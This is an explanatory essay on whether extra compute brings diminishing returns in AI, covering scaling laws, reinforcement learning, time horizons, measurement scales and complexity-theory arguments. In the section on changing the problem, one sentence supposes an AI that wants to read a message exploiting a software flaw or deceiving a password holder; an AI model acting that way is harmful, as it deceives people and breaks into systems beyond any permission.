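Although the method uses no information about compute, capability on this scale rises roughly logarithmically with compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. In three families of Meta's Llama models, tenfold more compute added 0.39 units on average, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If this trend continued for another 23 orders of magnitude, capability would rise by eight or nine times that gap. However, the estimate comes from only 12 models, and the averages for the three families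 range from 0.28 to 0.46 units.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used many more models but only one main test. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 50 per cent would rise to 69 per cent, then 83, 91 and 96 with each further tenfold increase. The odds grow by the same factor each time, but the gain in score shrinks from 19 percentage points to fewer than five because the score can't exceed 100.

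This helps to explain a much more pessimistic result from December 2025. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) also fitted a curve to MMLU-Pro scores and concluded that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. The gain depends heavily on where a model is on the curve. Shukla puts it at about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

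The curve levels off near 95 per cent, and Shukla anchored it to only two models. It also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is less than half as large. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight. But any percentage score must flatten near its maximum, and whether capability is also flattening depends on the scale used to measure it.

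### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The laws above describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Since 2024 developers have also increased the compute used for reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Inference is the process of running the model to produce an answer, and it uses more compute when, for example, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

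In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimated the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much inference compute, or about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning training. In this steep middle part of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 points for inference and 15 for reinforcement learning.

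Reinforcement learning seems inefficient because it provides so little feedback. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token of text, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens on a mathematics problem before it gets feedback on whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that pre-training yields more than 10,000 times as much information per operation. Combining several rough estimates, Ord suggests that matching the gain from 100 times as much pre-training compute would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

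Adding compute to reinforcement learning was still a good investment at first, because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. xAI suggested in July 2025 that the two were about equal for its Grok 4.

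Extra inference compute has a different drawback. A developer pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. According to Ord, reinforcement learning made early reasoning models better partly by letting them use chains of thought about 30 times longer. Training cost about 1 per cent more, while each answer could cost 30 times as much.

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to reinforcement learning directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, as

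R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

Here returns level off below 100 per cent, but the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. A curve that flattens in one experiment may therefore show only that the method has reached its limit, and a small technical change can restart progress.

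What reinforcement learning adds is also somewhat uncertain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. After training, the models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made them favour strategies they already had. The average number of different strategies the larger model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

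But in about 13 per cent of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. On one puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training also raised the rate of success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Cheng and colleagues could predict later results from early ones better for some training data and types of task than for others, so scaling laws for reinforcement learning are a weaker basis for long-range forecasts than those for pre-training.

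### The forecasts and the results of 2026

In October 2025, Ord expected that ten times as much reinforcement learning would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning, after which cheap gains from that source would end. Ord thought pre-training had also stalled, so developers might have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". Two months later, Shukla predicted that the next generation of models would be only marginally better and cost drastically more.

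Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, have risen sharply since its launch in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5 per cent. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the problems in a single run (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the tier.

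OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld and 25 per cent of those OpenAI could see, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which means it failed only about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones.

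The rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent is a gain of 6.6 in log-odds. If FrontierMath scores responded to compute as MMLU-Pro scores do, that gain would have required effective compute to grow by more than eight orders of magnitude in 14 months. At the recent rate of one order of magnitude a year, it would have grown by little more than one.

Part of the difference may come from the test. Scores rise steeply with capability when most of the problems are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them. A 19-fold rise in the score therefore doesn't show that capability grew 19-fold, but it does show that progress on one measure can be very fast even when returns on another are poor.

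Progress was also uneven. In the tables OpenAI published with the model, it came last on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Shukla's forecast has done badly as a prediction about AI in general, even if MMLU-Pro scores have little room left to rise. Ord's is harder to judge, because his estimate that reinforcement learning needs huge increases in compute may still be right for the methods of 2025, and he expected further gains from inference. But the rapid progress of 2026 counts against the broader conclusion that developers had largely run out of ways to turn compute into intelligence. In the later discussion of the series, Ord expected developers to return to pre-training for some gains and to combine all three kinds of scaling.

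### How much of the progress came from compute

For models released before the spring of 2025, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. They compare the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. Between the two periods, the top models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold (3.7 orders of magnitude), while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute (0.9 orders of magnitude).

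Ho and colleagues attribute less of the improvement to compute. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimate that better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 units a year even with fixed compute. The remaining 0.25 units, a little under half, would come from growth in compute. But the contribution from algorithms could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, mainly because nobody knows the returns to compute precisely. If extra compute helps less than they think, algorithms must account for more of the improvement.

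The two studies also count different things. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on a very large pre-training run, so it makes compute look especially important. Ho and colleagues include later reasoning models, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also find that the rate of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a few months before the first reasoning models appeared.

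The gains from reasoning models are hard to attribute to either better methods or more compute alone. Reinforcement learning is a better method, but much of its benefit comes from letting a model make good use of more inference compute. The method or the extra compute alone would have achieved much less. The same is true of systems that coordinate several AI agents. According to AgentWiki, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician scored 48 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, while the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19 per cent without such coordination.

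No public figures show, even roughly, how much of the largest jump came from more compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't state how much compute went into each. If Liu and Gore are right, better pre-training algorithms change the constants in the scaling laws but not the exponents, so they have the same effect as more compute. Their argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning or inference, which account for much of the recent growth in compute.

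## Why the size of the returns depends on how capability is measured

A language model's test score flattens as it approaches 100 per cent, while the log-odds of a correct answer, calculated from the same answers, can keep rising at a steady rate. Whether extra compute seems to bring diminishing returns therefore depends partly on which measure is used. Board games show this most clearly because each game has a clear result.

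### Three ways to describe the same games

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to win this share of the games, counting a draw as half a win:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

An Elo rating is a scaled logarithm of a player's Bradley-Terry strength. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂, the first wins with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), as if each held lottery tickets in proportion to their strength and one draw decided the game. The rating is 400 log₁₀ γ, so a player whose strength increases tenfold gains 400 points.

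*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how ratings grow with compute in the game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, rated them by playing them against each other, and played the best against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

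Ratings followed the same pattern on every board. Models trained with very little compute played no better than random. Each tenfold increase in training compute then added about 500 Elo points, until the models reached perfect play. On the 9 × 9 board, perfect play is about 2,000 points above random play, so getting from one to the other took around 10,000 times as much compute. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

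Since 400 points is a factor of ten in strength, 500 points is a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18. Strength therefore grows as compute to the power 1.25, which is faster than in proportion. Below the ceiling, a player with more training compute than its opponent would do as follows:

| Compute relative to opponent | Elo lead | Relative strength | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
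| 10 | 500 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,600 | 99.98% |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of Elo points and multiplies strength by 18. The share of games won rises by 45 percentage points with the first tenfold increase, 5 with the second and 0.3 with the third. Ord makes the same point about chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo and therefore exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

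Measuring capability by playing strength doesn't always show increasing returns, however. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago and found an exponent of only 0.55 in both games, so ten times as much compute made a player about 3.5 times stronger. They don't know why the exponent is higher for Hex, but suggest that the difference may come from the games or the shapes of the networks. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in Checkers and Oware, networks above a certain size abruptly lost strength. The large networks became better at late positions, which come up unusually often in those games, and worse at the early positions that matter more.

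In small games, strength also has a ceiling, because nobody can improve on perfect play. Nobody knows how far chess programs are from perfect play, and they may have many orders of magnitude of compute left to use. But a program on a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion, so further compute is no help in beating humans at chess, though it may help a great deal against other programs.

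### How small errors limit long tasks

Something similar happens when we measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is (1 − e)ⁿ. The longest task that the system completes with probability q is then

n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln q ÷ e

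The approximation works because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. For even odds of success, −ln q is 0.693, so an error rate of 1 per cent allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.5 per cent allows 138. Halving the error rate raises accuracy on a single step by only half a percentage point, but it doubles the length of the tasks the system can complete.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions understate the value of scaling. But the formula doesn't reduce the compute needed for a given improvement. If the error per step falls at the same rate as the avoidable part of a language model's prediction error, halving the error per step, and so doubling the length of the task, takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute. With the 6,800-fold reduction in error that the sixth-root law implies over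 23 orders of magnitude of compute, a system that could just manage one-hour tasks would manage 6,800-hour tasks, or more than three years of full-time work. This is the same improvement as the reduction in error, although it sounds far more impressive.

The assumption of a constant error rate is also only approximate. Sinha and colleagues tested it by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Yet even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. Larger models lasted longer, but errors became more frequent as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes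 afterwards. Planted mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

### Task length in human hours

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long a human expert takes. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its success rate, estimated from a fitted curve, is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* specifies that a long task must be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

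The step formula predicts that a system's horizon at 80 per cent reliability should be about a third of its horizon at 50 per cent, since ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 is 0.32. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. Ord, who had proposed a constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), withdrew the idea in February 2026 because he had come to think that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

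Even that doesn't follow from the curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The long tasks that a system completes are mostly ones that suit it, so the risk of failure seems to fall with length even if it never changes within any task. Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in this respect. In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks close to its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

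These details matter to anyone who needs high reliability. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord compares two curves that fit the data about equally well and finds that their estimates of the 99 per cent horizon differ by a factor of 20. A company could therefore know the exact length of task that its system completes half the time and still have little idea which tasks it can trust the system to do unsupervised.

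Human hours aren't a uniform measure of difficulty either. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A steady doubling of the horizon can therefore hide periods of faster and slower progress. The doubling time seems reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

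### Whether the biggest spender stays ahead

The choice of measure also affects forecasts about who will have powerful AI. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with little money will eventually almost match the richest. It compares a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one whose spending starts at the same level but grows about 3.6-fold each year. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both, multiplying the effective compute from a fixed budget by 1.4 × 2.8, or about 3.9, each year.

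By the Chinchilla law, both developers' prediction errors approach the same floor. The richer developer gets close first, then has almost nothing left to gain while the other catches up. With these growth rates, the gap between their errors peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may not stop advanced capabilities from spreading. They also acknowledge that competition could be an exception, since a tiny difference in skill can decide who wins, and that reinforcement learning might teach models things that human text doesn't contain.

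All three later joined a larger team, whose paper *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) shows how much this conclusion depends on the measure. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Suppose both developers start with one unit of effective compute, and after t years the richer has bᵗ and the poorer has aᵗ, where b > a > 1.

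Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek if more compute never makes the result worse. Both developers' results rise towards the same limit, so the difference between them must disappear. The theorem covers percentage scores and win rates, and also prediction error, which has a lower bound instead.

The second theorem concerns measures without an upper bound. If such a measure grows smoothly enough, it is meek only if it grows more slowly than ln ln C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The gap behaves very differently for different measures:

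- If capability equals C, the gap is bᵗ − aᵗ, which grows exponentially.
- If it equals ln C, the gap is t(ln b − ln a), which grows by the same amount every year.
- If it equals ln ln C, the gap is ln(t ln b) − ln(t ln a). The t cancels, leaving a constant, ln(ln b ÷ ln a).

Anything that grows more slowly than the last of these lets the poorer developer catch up. Even logarithmic returns, which sound severely diminishing, keep the richer developer's lead growing.

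The formula for task length shows how one improvement can be meek and mighty at once. Suppose both developers start with an error rate of 10 per cent per step, which falls with the sixth root of effective compute. The richer developer's compute grows tenfold a year and the poorer one's fourfold:

| Years | Error per step, richer | Error per step, poorer | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Steps at even odds, richer | Steps at even odds, poorer |
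|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 | 69 | 27 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.63% | 0.53 | 693 | 111 |
| 18 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.15 | 6,931 | 443 |

After year 6, the gap in accuracy shrinks while the gap in task length grows more than a hundredfold. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's work every few hours, wants it to be right within that interval, and will eventually notice little difference between the two developers' systems. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always prefer the richer developer's system.

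The theorems describe what happens as compute grows forever, which physics doesn't allow. When headroom is finite, whether a measure has an upper bound may matter less than how quickly it grows. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another 23 orders of magnitude would raise ln ln C only from 4.07 to 4.71. A measure that grew like this would barely change over that range despite having no upper bound, while a bounded measure could rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that gaps in meek measures usually widen before they close, and may take a long time to close. A small lead could therefore win a contest held before the gap closes, even if the lead is certain to disappear eventually.

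### What an infinite score would mean

An unbounded measure can also exaggerate progress. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If a system's reliability rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 and eventually to 100, this time goes to infinity, although the system has only stopped making mistakes. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or be poor at learning from experience or from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

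METR's tests of November 2026 give some evidence that abilities can separate like this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. No mathematical transformation of coding results could have predicted this, because coding tests don't cover these tasks.

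### What a claim of diminishing returns has to specify

A claim that extra compute brings diminishing returns is meaningful only if it specifies what the compute is supposed to achieve. Halving the error rate per step from 1 to 0.5 per cent raises the chance of completing a 10-step task from 90 to 95 per cent. The same improvement raises the chance from 37 to 61 per cent for a 100-step task, and from almost nothing to 0.7 per cent for a 1,000-step task. It would therefore look like diminishing returns to someone with short tasks, while someone with very long tasks would hardly see any returns yet.

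Anyone making the claim also has to specify which compute they are counting and over what range. Jones's models gained 500 Elo points from ten times as much training compute in the middle of the range, but nothing once they played perfectly. The returns can also differ between training compute, inference compute and effective compute, since a better algorithm increases only effective compute.

Finally, the size of the returns depends on how much value we assign to each improvement. If returns are logarithmic, about four more GPT-sized steps would be possible on Earth, and the last might be worth less than the first or more than all the others combined.

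## How hard problems absorb extra computation

On some tasks, extra computation achieves little by any measure, because each small increase in the size of the problem multiplies the work. By Forethought's estimates, hardware could improve by about 20 orders of magnitude if more efficient chips ran on all the sun's output. The benefit would depend on how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

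Consider a problem made of yes-or-no choices, such as which of n parcels to load into a van. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra parcel doubles the time it takes to try them all. A machine 10²⁰ times faster could handle only

log₂ 10²⁰ ≈ 66

more parcels. If the old machine could just manage 60, the new one could manage 126.

In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves per turn, so a program that examines every line of play does about 35 times as much work for each extra half-move (one move by one player). With 10²⁰ times as much computation, it could look about 13 half-moves further ahead (35¹³ is about 10²⁰). Good programs skip many positions, because once they find one reply that refutes a move, they don't need to examine the other replies. If a program always tried the best move first, it would examine only about the square root of the number of positions, and the same increase in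 computation would add about 26 half-moves.

Extra hardware helps much more with other problems. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n towns takes about n³ steps, so the extra hardware could handle more than four million times as many towns (10^(20/3)).

| Method | Steps needed | What 10²⁰ times as many steps allow |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices | 2ⁿ | 66 more choices |
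| Chess to a depth of d half-moves, all moves | 35ᵈ | 13 more half-moves |
| Chess with ideal pruning | 35^(d/2) | 26 more half-moves |
| Shortest routes between all pairs of n towns | n³ | 4.6 million times as many towns |

In the chess rows, every tenfold increase in computation adds the same two-thirds of a half-move, which is one theoretical reason to expect logarithmic returns. But a few more half-moves can make a program much stronger, as extra training did with Jones's Hex programs.

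### The argument that intelligence must level off

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. One example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. In the worst case, every known algorithm for an NP-hard problem takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

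Some sceptics think such problems would hold back any intelligence, however much hardware it had. The writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could do twice as much design work, which is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those designers. That is only about 70 per cent of the AI's level, and each later mind would also be less intelligent than the one that designed it.

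*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets out the general argument roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
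5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, even the most intelligent AI, or all AIs together, would have little effect on the world. Gwern agrees that the conclusion follows but considers every premise questionable or false. Naam's version has a simpler flaw, because an AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. Naam also holds the amount of computation fixed, while a successful AI could acquire more.

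### Typical cases and good approximations

Gwern's first reply is that a problem can be NP-hard because of a few very hard cases that rarely come up. Programs have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities, although trying every tour would be hopeless. Another program solved a planning task by turning it into a problem with 1.46 million true-or-false variables and more than 141 million conditions. This was possible because practical problems have structure. Setting one variable often forces the values of many others, so the program can rule out enormous numbers of combinations without trying them.

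Mathematics is a good test of this reply. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on hard problems need never run out of work. Gwern answered that Go is also computationally hard, yet programs had already surpassed humans at it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. No program can prove every true statement, but mathematicians care about particular statements, and many of those have turned out to be within reach.

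The second reply is that a nearly perfect answer is usually enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by eliminating that difference.

Such results are far better than theory guarantees. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that a method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the 1.5 by 10⁻³⁶. The guarantee is as loose as 50 per cent because it must hold for the worst possible map, whereas the 0.0474 per cent figure is for the real one.

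Some problems are hard even to approximate beyond a certain point. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Aaronson, the conjecture implies that for a range of problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the approximation that a standard method guarantees. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. The standard method guarantees about 88 per cent of the maximum. Approximation is therefore a weaker reply than it was when Gwern wrote, but only for someone who needs a guarantee on every possible network.

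Neither reply works against good encryption. Its designers choose keys at random to make the typical case as hard as they can, and a key that is nearly right decrypts nothing. If an attacker has to try every key, 20 orders of magnitude more hardware can break keys only 66 binary digits longer, and the defender can add 128 digits with little extra computation.

### Faster machines, easier problems and small advantages

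Gwern also points out that two agents facing the same kind of growth can differ greatly in speed. Careful programming and specialised chips can make the same algorithm run several orders of magnitude faster. How much this helps depends on the task. A millionfold speedup lets a cubic algorithm handle problems 100 times larger, which undermines the third premise, but it lets an exhaustive search handle only about 20 more binary choices, which does not.

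Changing the problem is often more useful. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor. Gwern lists ways in which America's National Security Agency obtained secrets without solving the mathematics behind the encryption, such as planting bugs in computers on their way to customers and stealing keys. An AI that wanted to read a message could look for a flaw in the software or deceive someone who had the password. Changing the problem works wherever there is an easier route to the goal, but not when the goal is the hard calculation itself, such as computing the exact behaviour of a large quantum system.

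The last reply concerns the fourth and fifth premises. A small advantage can decide a contest. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The difference implies Komodo would win about 94 per cent of games, ignoring draws, and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Advantages also accumulate outside games. An investor who earns 1 per cent a year more than a rival will have about 64 per cent more money after 50 years, if they start with the same amount.

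This is a strong reply for war, trade and other competitive tasks, as long as the rival doesn't get an equally good system. It is much weaker for tasks without an opponent. If a drug company needs to find one molecule among 10⁴⁰, searching ten times as many as its competitors doesn't help unless it finds the right one.

Animal brains suggest that extra computation can have large consequences even when its returns diminish. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but Gwern doubts that it is 284 times as clever. A human has 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and humans now control much of the planet. Language and accumulated knowledge also contributed to that control, so we can't infer from neuron counts how much of it came from bigger brains.

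Gwern concludes that complexity theory proves at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues are likewise certain that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. That conclusion is much weaker than the claim that intelligence levels off near the human level.

### Better search instead of more search

The worked example assumes that the search method stays the same while the hardware improves. Improving the method can achieve far more. Suppose a chess program examines all 35 moves in each position to a depth of ten half-moves, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ positions. If a trained network could reliably pick out the three moves worth considering, the program could look 32 half-moves ahead while examining the same number of positions. Exhaustive search would need about 10³⁴ times as much hardware to look that far.

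Guidance has drawbacks, since the network needs computation to judge each position and may discard the one surprising move that wins. But with guidance, extra computation can be valuable even when brute force is hopeless, because developers can use it to teach the network where to look. The quality of the guidance depends partly on what there is to learn from, which constrains even an ideal learner.

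The same applies to the search for algorithms. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that evolved faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) and better circuits for chips. There are far too many possible algorithms to test them all, so these systems have to build on promising candidates.

### What the proofs of October 2026 changed

Much of the theory of hard problems relied on conjectures, and several of them failed in October 2026. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false to meet a list of conditions. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant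 c above zero. If that were true, 10^20 times as much hardware could never let any algorithm handle more than about 66/c additional variables in the worst case.

The hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(Kn · log log n ÷ √(log n))

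where K is a constant. The exponent still rises with n, but slightly more slowly than n itself, so no fixed c can work. Anthropic found another algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model discovered its core on 16 October without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Both companies have proofs that a computer checked in the language Lean.

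The improvement is tiny at any realistic size. If K were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. But Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it remains an exhaustive search for every problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no computer could store a problem large enough to benefit.

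The result also does not extend to all hard problems. Translating a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears, and Fortnow reports that the best exact algorithm still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Hardware twenty orders of magnitude more powerful would therefore add only about 66 cities in the worst case.

Two conjectures about easier problems were disproved in the same month, with equally small practical effects. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) reduced the time for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n towns from n³ to n^2.9995, if the distances are whole numbers of moderate size. With 10²⁰ times as much hardware, the new exponent would allow only about 0.25% more towns than the old one. The same paper reduced the time for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers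 from n² to n^1.9992.

Matrix multiplication improved much more. The school method takes n³ steps, and by August 2026 the best known exponent was about 2.371. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that no lower exponent is possible. With an exponent of 2.25, 20 orders of magnitude more hardware would allow matrices about 770 million times larger on each side, compared with 4.6 million times for the school method. But an exponent describes only how the number of steps grows with matrix size, and a method with a better exponent can still be slower at every size people use.

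These results make experts' failure to solve a problem weaker evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't yet make extra hardware much more useful on the hardest problems.

### Whether P equals NP

The largest question is whether P equals NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). If P equals NP, some algorithm solves every problem in NP in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. If that algorithm took about n³ steps, the extra hardware in the worked example could solve problems millions of times larger, rather than problems with just 66 more choices.

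Most experts think that P and NP differ. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes William Gasarch's reasons for thinking so, written about two years earlier. One is that many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms for NP-hard problems. That reason looks weaker now, because people had also tried and failed to beat n³ for shortest routes. His stronger reason is that a fast algorithm for any one NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. The conjectures about shortest routes and sums of three numbers had no comparable support.

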